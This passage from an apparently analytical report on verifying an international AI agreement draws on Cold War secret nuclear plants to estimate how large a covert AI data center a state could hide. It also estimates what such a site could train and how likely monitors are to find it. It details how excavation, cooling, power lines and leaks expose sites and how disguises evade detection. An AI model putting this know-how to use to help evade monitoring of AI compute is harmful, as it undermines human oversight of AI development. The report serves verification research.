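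The most helpful interview was with a German former prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor near Tomsk. He had seen about 12,000 prisoners go to work in a fenced area in 1949, and his supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium, slightly enriched in uranium-235, on the hat of an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. A U-2 photographed the site on August 21, 1957, exactly where the tailor had said it was.

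The pictures showed an installation of about 40 square miles, with a power station estimated at 400 MW that builders were still expanding. They also showed a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Lowenhaupt puts the plant at one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge's, which by then drew about 2,000 MW. If power rose in proportion to size, the Soviet plant drew roughly 330 MW.

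*New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) dates the start of enrichment at Tomsk to 1953. The plant had been running for about four years before the United States had a clear picture of it, although it was probably smaller at first. This is the closest well-documented case to a hidden site of hundreds of megawatts. Even so, the CIA had suspected atomic work around Tomsk for years, though it did not know where the plant was or what it did.

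### Krasnoyarsk-26, reactors inside a mountain

Krasnoyarsk-26, now called Zheleznogorsk, produced plutonium in three reactors that started up between 1958 and 1964. The reactors were 200 to 250 m underground, in tunnels that also housed a chemical plant and laboratories. Bukharin and colleagues put the heat output of each reactor at 1,600 to 1,800 MW. Because this figure doesn't measure electricity use, it doesn't show how large a power supply the Soviet Union could hide. Together the three reactors gave off about 5,000 MW of heat, 25 times as much as a 200 MW data center.

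Cooling water from the Yenisei River carried away almost all of the heat. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the tunnels had fans with a capacity of about 1 million cubic meters of air an hour. If that air warmed by 20°C, it would remove only about 7 MW. A 200 MW data center cooled by air alone would need 30 times as much airflow. Monitors looking for an underground site of that size should therefore expect a large water intake or rows of cooling equipment on the surface.

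Soviet planners knew that cooling could reveal a plant. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, wrote a letter asking for the first plutonium plant to be moved to a lake because steam from cooling towers would be visible. He dismissed the objection that pilots might use the lake as a landmark, since the region had many similar lakes. The letter appears in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, a study of Soviet secrecy.

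Excavation was just as conspicuous. About 27,000 prisoners worked on Krasnoyarsk-26, and they removed several million cubic meters of rock. A 200 MW data center would require removing perhaps a tenth as much. At the density assumed earlier for a 10 MW building, it would need about 40,000 square meters of floor, or 240,000 cubic meters if the rooms are 6 m high. A state could more plausibly explain an excavation of that size as a mine or a road tunnel.

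The United States learned of the site long before the first reactor started:

- **Early 1951.** A defector reported that trainloads of mining equipment had gone there the year before. He wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was mining uranium.
- **By 1952.** Every administrative center in the area had disappeared from the official annual list, an omission that itself marked the area as important.
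- **Early 1957.** The United States recovered a camera balloon that had drifted across Siberia. Its photographs showed a new city and what looked like a vast mine.
- **Mid-1957.** A source at the site told the CIA that the plant was "entirely underground."
- **August 1957.** A U-2 flight over the area failed because of cloud.

*CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) reports that the mid-1957 source also described great heat rising from the elevator shaft. The heat can't have come from the reactors, because the first one started in August 1958. A state that builds underground therefore has to worry about what workers notice even during construction.

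Satellite images later showed how the site got its electricity. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970; Dodonovo was the CIA's name for Krasnoyarsk-26) traces power from the regional grid through a main substation to the underground area. It also lists two 35-kilovolt lines from another substation. Lines of that voltage usually carry 10 to 20 MW each, so those two could not have supplied a 200 MW data center, though the main substation may have delivered more. The center's analysts could not determine what two groups of above-ground factory buildings were for.

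Moscow founded Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed nuclear city, in 1950. American intelligence learned that the site existed about a year later, although Moscow did not officially acknowledge its closed nuclear cities until 1992.

### Buildings that everyone could see

The Soviet Union was much better at hiding what happened inside its plants. A uranium metal factory near Novosibirsk was called the "Stalin Auto Works." It stood so close to the Trans-Siberian Railroad that foreign attachés photographed it from the train in 1952 and 1954. A defector had already reported the plant, and an American official later identified it by comparing the photographs with an old industrial file. Without the defector's report, the cover story might have lasted much longer.

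By 1965, according to Bukharin, American intelligence had found every Soviet center for making bomb material. Analysts could also use images and a study of the grid to estimate fairly accurately how much electricity the gaseous diffusion plants consumed. But they did not know how efficiently the plants used it, so their estimates of enriched uranium output remained very uncertain.

They also missed a change of technology. In 1957 a pilot plant at Novouralsk, another closed city, began to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which need far less electricity than diffusion. A full industrial plant was running by 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge to be unlikely. Under an AI agreement, a good estimate of a site's megawatts may likewise fail to show which machines are using the power and how much those machines can do.

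Some factories and institutes that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads may have escaped notice altogether in the 1960s. They were in Moscow and other large cities and did not look unusual. This supports the view that industrial disguise is the easiest kind. But Bukharin gives no power figures for these sites, and ordinary engineering works rarely need hundreds of megawatts.

### Plants in China and Iran

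Other famous secret plants show little about hiding large loads. China began to dig Plant 816, an underground plutonium complex near Chongqing, in the late 1960s. It abandoned the project in 1984, declassified it in 2002 and later opened the tunnels to tourists. The Chinese public did not know about the complex for about 35 years, but the reactor never ran. The plant therefore shows that a state can hide an enormous excavation from its own citizens, but not that anyone could hide the power or heat of a working site.

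Outsiders exposed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow before they went into operation. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002. The United States, Britain and France announced in September 2009 that Iran was building Fordow inside a mountain near Qom, a few days after Iran had written to the International Atomic Energy Agency about it. The three governments had been following the project for some time. Both plants use centrifuges, so they needed far less than 100 MW. Iran, despite its experience of secrecy, could not finish a small plant under a mountain unnoticed, so a much larger one would presumably be harder to hide.

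| Plant | Scale | What the state hid, and from whom | For how long | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 269 MW of electricity | Purpose, from the public | Under 3 years | American announcement |
| Tomsk-7 | About 330 MW of electricity | Location and function, from the US | 8 years | Former residents, a hat and a U-2 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | About 5,000 MW of heat | Existence, from the US | About 1 year | Defector |
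| Plant 816 | Never ran | Existence, from the public | About 35 years | Chinese declassification |
| Natanz | Well below 100 MW | Existence, from inspectors | A year or two | Opposition group |
| Fordow | Well below 100 MW | Existence, from inspectors | Two years or more | Western intelligence |

### How far the precedents carry

Someone who believes that a state could hide hundreds of megawatts today might argue from these cases as follows:

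1. States have run secret plants that used hundreds of megawatts.
2. Those plants stayed secret from determined rivals for as long as a covert training run would need.
3. A data center of the same power would be no easier to find.
4. Monitors today would do no better than the intelligence agencies of the time.

Oak Ridge and Tomsk-7 show that secret plants drawing hundreds of megawatts have existed. It is more doubtful that they stayed secret for long enough. Only Tomsk-7 both drew this much power and ran for years before a rival located it, and even then the rival knew roughly where to look.

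Russia has since disclosed its Soviet-era nuclear cities, so historians can check what American intelligence missed. The lists of raided bitcoin mines don't allow this check, because they leave out the mines that nobody found. Five of the ten closed cities were built to produce or process bomb material, and the United States had found all five by 1965. By the same arithmetic as for the satellite classifier, five out of five is compatible with a detection rate as low as 55%. Finding them also took up to 19 years, whereas monitors of an AI agreement would need to succeed within two.

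On balance, a data center might well be slightly harder to find than a nuclear plant of the same power. Tomsk-7 covered about 100 square kilometers and needed a town for its workers, while the halls of a 200 MW data center would fit on 4 hectares. A data center also leaves no traces of uranium on people's clothing. But its computers have to be recent, so the state would need to import tens of thousands of new chips while a monitoring agency was watching, which nuclear planners never had to do.

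Monitors would clearly do better today. No American plane flew over the plutonium plant in the Urals until almost 15 years after work on it began. The U-2's best pictures covered a strip only five miles wide, and one of its flights in August 1957 found a town of 20,000 people that American intelligence had not known about. Satellites now pass over every country repeatedly, and private companies sell the images. If cloud hid a site on 70% of passes, a single flight would usually fail, as it did at Krasnoyarsk, but the chance of ten passes all failing would be under 3%.

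Analysts can still miss a site that better cameras have photographed. The same U-2 flights photographed a group of uranium mines that analysts did not notice for another year. A modern search produces far more images, and the false-alarm figures for satellite classifiers suggest that it also turns up thousands of buildings that might be data centers. Because of satellites, it is now much harder to hide that a large site exists than to hide what it is for.

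Leaks matter for both. If each of N people who know the secret has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it survives t years is:

chance of secrecy = (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it each year, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 5% chance of lasting three years, and one shared by 100 people has a 74% chance. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the true rate is unknown and depends on the country. The Soviet Union tried hard to reduce it. It used prisoners with long sentences to build its nuclear cities, then moved them to remote camps, and it kept German scientists away from secret work for two years before letting them go home. Defectors and returning Germans still supplied much of what the CIA knew about the Soviet nuclear program.

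An agreement could make leaks more likely by providing for whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective and note that they have strong precedent. They would work better with staff who understand the data center's purpose than with builders who think it is a warehouse. A state could limit how many people know, but it would need skilled engineers to keep a large training run going, and they would know what they were working on.

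The precedents therefore support a limit in the hundreds of megawatts only for a site with a convincing false purpose. To hide the existence of a site that large, a state would have to repeat what the Soviet Union managed at Tomsk-7, but under much closer observation than the Soviet Union faced. The Soviet Union failed to hide the existence of Krasnoyarsk-26, even though it had a mountain to build inside, a closed region and the labor of tens of thousands of prisoners.

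### A visible site with unknown contents

Since 2024, commercial satellite images have shown very large construction works southwest of Beijing, which press reports describe as a future military command center. Some commentators have speculated that the site will also contain AI computing, but no public evidence supports this.

Images can show how much a builder digs and, later, the site's power lines and cooling equipment. They cannot show what is inside a bunker, and a command center also needs backup generators, cooling and thick concrete. But a training cluster of hundreds of megawatts would need far more electricity and cooling than offices and communications rooms do, so monitors could estimate an upper limit on the site's computing from outside. If that limit were high, only an inspection could settle what the power was for, and few governments would willingly open a military headquarters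 to foreign inspectors.

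## What a hidden site of a given power could train

A hidden 100 MW site with current chips could do about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP of training in four months, slightly more than xAI used for Grok 3, the largest known training run in early 2025. A leading developer now probably uses about seven times the site's four-month total to train its largest model. Whether this gap makes a hidden site harmless depends mainly on whether the leading developers keep advancing or an agreement stops them.

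### From megawatts to training compute

The conversion takes one more multiplication after the one that turns power into chips:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

At 1.1 kW of facility power per H100e, 100 MW supports about 90,000 H100e. Each peaks at 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP) per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the whole site does 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP over 120 days (10.4 million seconds). The table repeats the calculation for other site sizes. In it, "current chips" are the Nvidia B200s and B300s at Colossus 2, and H100s need 1.9 kW each.

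| Facility power | H100s, 120 days | H100s, two years | Current chips, 120 days | Current chips, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 30 MW | 6.5 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 300 MW | 6.5 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 MW | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 |

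Grok 3's training run can be used to check this method. By this method, 150 MW of H100s would do 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days, and Epoch AI estimates that the actual run used 3.5 × 10^26. The match is partly luck. xAI fitted more chips into 150 MW than the table assumes but probably ran them at a lower utilisation, which would offset some of the difference.

The number format matters more than anything else in the table. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles every entry. Parshall assumes 8-bit, which is the main reason that analysis gets 10^27 FLOP in two years from 32 MW of H100s, while the table gives only 4.0 × 10^26 for 30 MW. A cautious monitor should assume that a covert developer can use the faster format. However, the two-year figures are generous estimates because they assume that the site never stops running.

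### How far behind the frontier that would be

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger models without publishing their training compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and almost 5 × 10^27 by December. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a lower figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for pretraining the largest models of 2026. A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, give or take a factor of two.

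The frontier also advances during a hidden run, so the run should be compared with the frontier on the day it ends. If fivefold growth a year continues, the largest run will be about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP in April 2027 and 6.2 × 10^28 in December 2028. The next table compares these figures with hidden runs that start now on current chips. The lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest run to the hidden run, divided by the logarithm of five.

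| Facility power | 120-day run: frontier ÷ hidden | Years behind | Two-year run: frontier ÷ hidden | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 110 | 2.9 | 280 | 3.5 |
| 30 MW | 38 | 2.3 | 92 | 2.8 |
| 100 MW | 11 | 1.5 | 28 | 2.1 |
| 300 MW | 4 | 0.8 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 MW | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 |

Using H100s adds four months to each lag, and a factor-of-two error in the frontier estimate changes each lag by five months. The two-year columns are less certain because they extend the trend further. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts only 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the largest pretraining run of 2028. A two-year run at 100 MW would then be behind the frontier by a factor of 9 instead of 28.

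Known models make these numbers easier to picture:

- **10 MW.** A 120-day run would match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.
- **30 MW.** The run would fall a little short of Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.
- **100 MW.** The site would have nearly as many H100e as the clusters of 100,000 H100s for which Google and Anthropic probably sized Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to another forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*.
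- **300 MW.** The run would come close to the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP estimated for the largest models of 2026.

Measuring a small site by its lag behind the single largest training run can understate its capability. A hidden 30 MW site could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that threshold. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

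### Lag by power and lag by compute

How far a hidden site lags the largest declared site depends on whether they are compared by power or by computing speed. Colossus 1 reached 300 MW in March 2025, so a hidden 300 MW site today is 21 months behind by power. But 300 MW of current chips provides about 270,000 H100e, while Colossus 1 had 200,000. No declared site had as many as 270,000 until New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025, so the hidden site is less than 18 months behind by computing speed.

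Since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. In June 2026 Colossus 2 had about 12 times the power of a 100 MW site, and about 12 times the computing capacity of a 100 MW site with the same chips. A 12-fold increase is about 3.6 doublings, which take about 36 months for power and 25 months for computing capacity. The difference between these two times grows with the size of the gap between the sites.

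The compute figure is the right one for judging what a site can train. It is also closer to the record, since the largest declared site had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 100,000 a month later, about 22 months before June 2026. The power figure compares the hidden site with an older one whose chips delivered less compute per megawatt. If the hidden site also has old chips, it loses much of this advantage. A 100 MW site with H100s has only 53,000 H100e, so by compute it was about 31 months behind in June 2026.

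These lags are longer than those for training runs because a frontier run probably uses only about a third of the largest site. If a hidden site has fixed power but always has the newest chips, the gap between it and the largest site widens 2.3-fold a year, as fast as the largest site's power grows. If it keeps its original chips, the gap widens 3.3-fold a year. Tracking new chips can therefore weaken a hidden site even if nobody finds it.

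Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed per watt of leading systems improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a 100 MW site that could still get the newest chips would have about 250,000 H100e by mid-2030. It would be able to do 10^27 FLOP in 120 days, which takes about 270 MW today.

### Why a longer run stops helping

A state that cannot hide more power might try to compensate with time, but only up to the longest run worth starting. The formula for that limit comes from *The Longest Training Run* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline D, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If the developer buys chips and starts training at time S, the total by the deadline is proportional to

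e^(g × S) × (D − S)

Waiting increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when the run's length, D − S, is 1/g years. Anyone planning a longer run would do better to start later.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to g. For current conditions, Parshall assumes yearly growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.67, so the longest useful run is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. Under a strict agreement, Parshall assumes much slower growth, and the longest useful run is about two years.

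Epoch AI now leaves spending out of its estimate of the longest useful training run, because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run that is already under way. Counting only progress in hardware and algorithms, it estimates 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Its original estimates, which used 2022 growth rates, ranged from 2.5 months with all three factors to 3.6 years with hardware alone. So most of the disagreement over the longest useful run is about which kinds of progress a developer would miss by starting early.

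The lag table shows the same effect. A two-year run at 100 MW does six times as much training as a 120-day run but ends 2.1 years behind the frontier instead of 1.5. When the frontier grows fivefold a year, a run of seven and a half months has the shortest lag, 1.4 years.

The model is better as a rough upper limit on the length of a run than as a description of what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs stayed within all of the model's limits except the shortest, but that the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose the length of a run. Developers can also save a partly trained model and continue with better methods or machines, which would make long runs more attractive. A commenter on the 2022 article gives an example of how wasteful this can be. OpenAI kept changing its system for the video game Dota 2 throughout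 training, then trained the final design from scratch with only 20% as much training.

If monitors track all new chips, a state with a hidden site gains no better hardware by waiting, and a larger budget doesn't help it. Better algorithms are then the only reason to wait. The longest useful run is 11 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, or two and a half years if they improve by 50% a year. If research stopped altogether, waiting would bring no benefit, and only breakdowns and the risk of discovery would limit the length of the run.

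Replying to a comment, one of the Epoch AI researchers concluded that nobody is likely to surprise the world with a powerful model trained for years in secret. That conclusion depends on everyone else advancing quickly, so it does not follow under an agreement that stops their progress.

### The case that a hidden project stays behind

AI 2040, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, makes the most detailed argument that a large hidden project would not matter much. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Declared projects keep adding chips but face heavy restrictions on research into better algorithms. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The whole world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, around half of which are used for AI research and development.

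So the covert project has 1/400 of the world's compute and 1/200 of what declared research has. The argument is that the project advances very slowly because compute is a main driver of progress. In the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI 2040 team explains why the plan expands compute and restricts algorithms: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." A secret project can easily copy a published idea, but it has to obtain every chip it uses.

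The covert project could also be larger. AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the rules competently. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that monitors find them.

Comparing a hidden project with the world's total compute understates what it could train. By the formula above, a project with 500,000 H100e could do 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 120 days and 1.2 × 10^28 in two years. It could match the largest training runs of late 2026 in about five months. It would be far behind the frontier of 2029 but would still have a model on the scale of today's best. The project would need about 550 MW with current chips, or 290 MW with the more efficient ones that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion. Whether one site of that size could stay hidden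 is a separate question.

AI 2040's reassurance therefore depends on declared compute continuing to grow. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, objects that this growth creates "dry tinder", because developers could quickly turn all that compute to the research the agreement had held back if the agreement broke down. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a variant that limits compute instead of algorithms and would be easier to enforce. But capping declared compute makes each hidden chip matter more. If governments went further and dismantled the chip industry, 100,000 hidden chips could become a serious strategic advantage.

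Commenters on the post raise two other objections. The first is that the covert project might rediscover the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop. This is a strong objection, although the project would have far less compute for experiments. The second is that a human brain may need only one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second, so 1.5 million H100e would equal at least 1.5 million brains. This suggests that hardware of that size might be enough for very powerful AI, but it doesn't show that anybody knows what software to run on it.

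### Better algorithms and stolen models

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Published estimates of this reduction range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and warns that the evidence is poor.

How much a small site could achieve depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Suppose that a 10 MW site does its 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of two years from now. If methods become twice as efficient each year, that run would be equivalent to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, about as much as Claude Opus 4. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would be equivalent to 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the largest run of late 2026. In both cases developers with larger sites would use the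 same methods, so the small site would not catch up with the frontier. But the size of site needed to reach any fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, would fall.

A small site may not get the full benefit of new algorithms. In experiments described in the same article, the transformer, a modern design, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this advantage kept growing at larger scales, the frontier would gain more from new algorithms than a hidden site would. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than a 10 MW site could do in 120 days, so they are weak evidence about either the frontier or a hidden site.

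Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, which are easy to copy. A small project can train its model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. A covert developer could do this with any strong model whose outputs it can collect, so access to declared models reduces the compute that a hidden site needs.

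Stealing a model saves the most compute, because the thief can skip pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart that had extra training in reasoning and more time to answer. With a small amount of extra compute, the score rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The gains depended on a strong base model, which a thief would have.

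According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. A 10 MW site with current chips would reach that limit in about eight hours. Searching for large buildings cannot enforce such a limit, so enforcement depends on accounting for chips and protecting the models themselves.

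### If the frontier stands still

An agreement that stops large training runs also stops the frontier from moving away. The models that already exist remain, so a covert developer would have to exceed about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train something larger than anyone else has. With current chips, the time needed to reach that level is:

- 81 days at 1,000 MW
- 9 months at 300 MW
- 2.2 years at 100 MW
- 7.4 years at 30 MW
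- 22 years at 10 MW

The two smallest sites could finish sooner if algorithms kept improving. At 50% improvement a year, the fastest plan is to wait for better methods and then train for two and a half years. A 30 MW site would match today's frontier after about five years in total, and a 10 MW site after about eight, so monitors would still have years to find either site. At 100 MW and above, they would have two years or less before the covert developer matched today's frontier, and half that if it trained in the 8-bit format.

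AI 2040's conclusion does not automatically apply to a freeze, because the 400-fold gap exists only if the world keeps building declared data centers. A covert developer that is behind is also less dangerous while others have stronger systems to defend themselves with. Under a freeze, the covert developer would eventually have a stronger model than any of the defenders.

### Measured against proposed treaty limits

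The proposed ceilings on training compute differ so much that a hidden site could be large enough to exceed one but too small to reach another. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four proposals with numerical ceilings. *An International Agreement* bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bans it above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the ban at 10^27 and require a license from 10^25. The table shows the smallest site that could reach each ceiling.

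| Ceiling for one run | Current chips, 120 days | Current chips, two years | H100s, 120 days | H100s, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.27 MW | 0.04 MW | 0.46 MW | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 MW | 0.44 MW | 4.6 MW | 0.76 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 MW | 44 MW | 460 MW | 76 MW |

A search that relies on the size of a site cannot enforce the two lower ceilings, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2.7 MW for four months, well below the 10 MW at which satellites can recognize an undisguised data center. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs fewer than 250 H100e. Whether monitors can enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP depends on whether a state can hide 50, 100 or 300 MW. But a two-year run could break that ceiling with only 44 MW, or 22 MW in the 8-bit format.

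*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes moving every group of more than 16 H100e into a monitored facility, rather than relying on finding large sites. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster small enough to escape the rule could hardly break the 10^24 FLOP ceiling. However, monitors would then have the difficult task of accounting for very small groups of chips.

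The proposal sets its ceiling low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. Two existing models exceed it: DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24. A hidden 10 MW site could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in 13 days. That would break the agreement but add little to what the site's owner could do, since anyone can download both models. A serious violation under this proposal would be a run far above the ceiling, and a 100 MW site could exceed the ceiling 370-fold in 120 days.

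A higher ceiling is easier to enforce but allows more dangerous models, and it would have to come down over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for any given ability, so *An International Agreement* also restricts research. If those restrictions limited algorithmic progress to 50% a year, the compute needed for a given ability would still fall by a factor of 58 in ten years. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 to give the same protection. A site of less than 5 MW with today's chips could exceed that lower ceiling in four months.

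## Setting a limit and stating how sure it is

A large industrial state probably has about an even chance of keeping one 150 MW site hidden for two years. For a small state that has to import its chips, the figure is about 25 MW. Both figures are judgments based on uncertain inputs, with a range of 40 to 300 MW for the large state and 5 to 100 MW for the small one. Published estimates of what a state could hide vary from 11 MW to more than 1,600 MW, largely because they measure different things.

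### What the published estimates measure

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to a verdict on a single site. They cannot fully rule out that a state could actively conceal a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They give no probability for either size and say active concealment is under-investigated. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* is no more specific, calling the remaining risk from underwater sites "non-zero". Such statements hold whether a site has a 40% or a 2% chance of staying hidden, so an analyst cannot write them directly into an agreement.

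Koopmanschap and Barten set an outer bound of about a million chips. They start from the 4.5 million chips, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that Epoch AI had not traced to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of those to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of them too.

A million chips is far too high a limit for one site, because it assumes that every untraced chip is in the same building. That building would need about 1,100 MW, several times what the largest industrial host could mask. The total number of hidden chips across all sites may be more than a million, because a government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site.

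The covert project in AI 2040 has about 500,000 H100e, which would need 550 MW at a single site. But the AI Futures Project estimated only how many chips would be diverted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, summarizes the method in its covert project supplement. Most chips are in data centers too big to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects this to account for 98.5% of existing chips. The method doesn't show whether the missing 1.5% would be in one building or fifty. The AI Futures Project accepts this gap because it calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage.

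The answer also changes about sevenfold depending on whether the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips or of China's. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and later to China's chips. The AI Futures Project's own range, 0.1–1.4%, is a share of the world's AI compute. If each of the 20.2 million chips counts as one H100e, 1.5% of the world's stock is about 300,000 H100e, or 330 MW with current chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of China's stock, both roughly 2.8 million H100e, and 1.5% of that is 42,000 H100e, or 46 MW.

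| Estimate | H100e | MW with current chips | MW with H100s | Refers to one site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively concealed site, lower figure | 10,000 | 11 | 19 | Yes |
| Actively concealed site, upper figure | 100,000 | 110 | 190 | Yes |
| Covert project in AI 2040 | 500,000 | 550 | 950 | No |
| Chips with no known owner | 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 1,900 | Only as an outer bound |
| AI Futures Project's median for diverted chips | 1,500,000 | 1,650 | 2,850 | No |

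Two of the estimates are for a single site, and they range from 11 to 190 MW. The others are limits on a whole secret program, which may have many sites.

### Several methods and several years

Monitors will use more than one method. If the methods fail independently of each other, the site's chances of escaping them multiply:

chance of escaping = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Here each p is the chance that one method finds the site. As an invented example, suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding it, electricity records 40% and informants 30%. The chance that the site escapes all three is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%.

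The methods are unlikely to be independent. Placing a data center inside a smelter's grounds, for example, deceives both satellite analysts and electricity analysts. If the three methods overlapped completely, so that any site the satellites missed would also escape the other two, the chance of escaping would be 50%. The true figure is between that and the figure for independent methods. Informants probably add the most, because a disguise that works from outside doesn't fool the people who run the machines. A second satellite adds the least. Dependence can also help the monitors, since they can use a suspicious image to decide which electricity records to check and where to send an inspector.

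Risk accumulates over time in the same way. A site with a 30% chance of discovery each year has a 70% chance of surviving one year and a 49% chance of surviving two. If construction takes a year, such a site has a 62% chance of staying hidden until the end of a four-month training run, or 34% for a two-year run.

These figures assume that the risk of being found is the same every year, but a site that has survived for a while probably has a good disguise. Suppose that half of all sites have good disguises, with a 5% risk of being found each year, and half have poor ones, with a 55% risk. The average risk in the first year is still 30%. But 55% of sites remain hidden after two years and 40% after five, compared with 49% and 17% if every site had a constant 30% risk. Four-fifths of the sites that survive two years have good disguises, so the chance of finding one in the third year is only 14%.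 Monitors who have searched for years without finding a site should therefore be less reassured than they would be if the risk were constant.

### How much risk deters a state

Parshall takes a condition for deterrence from a textbook on inspection. A rational state cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The gain is the value of a successful secret project to the state, and the penalty is the harm the state would suffer if the project were discovered. If the penalty is three times the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so monitors with a 30% chance of finding the site would deter that state. If the gain is three times the penalty, they would need at least a 75% chance.

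According to the formula, Parshall's 95% standard is necessary only against a state that values success at least 19 times as much as it fears discovery. Someone who believes that the first country to build a far more capable AI will dominate the others might think a rival government values success that much. Monitors need less than 95% against a government that expects sanctions or an air strike and doubts that the model would help it much.

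The chance in the formula is the cheating state's own estimate. A secret detection method deters nobody until other governments suspect it exists, so monitors have a reason to reveal some of what they can do. The formula also treats discovery as a total loss, although a state caught after 18 months may already have a trained model.

### A large industrial state with its own chips

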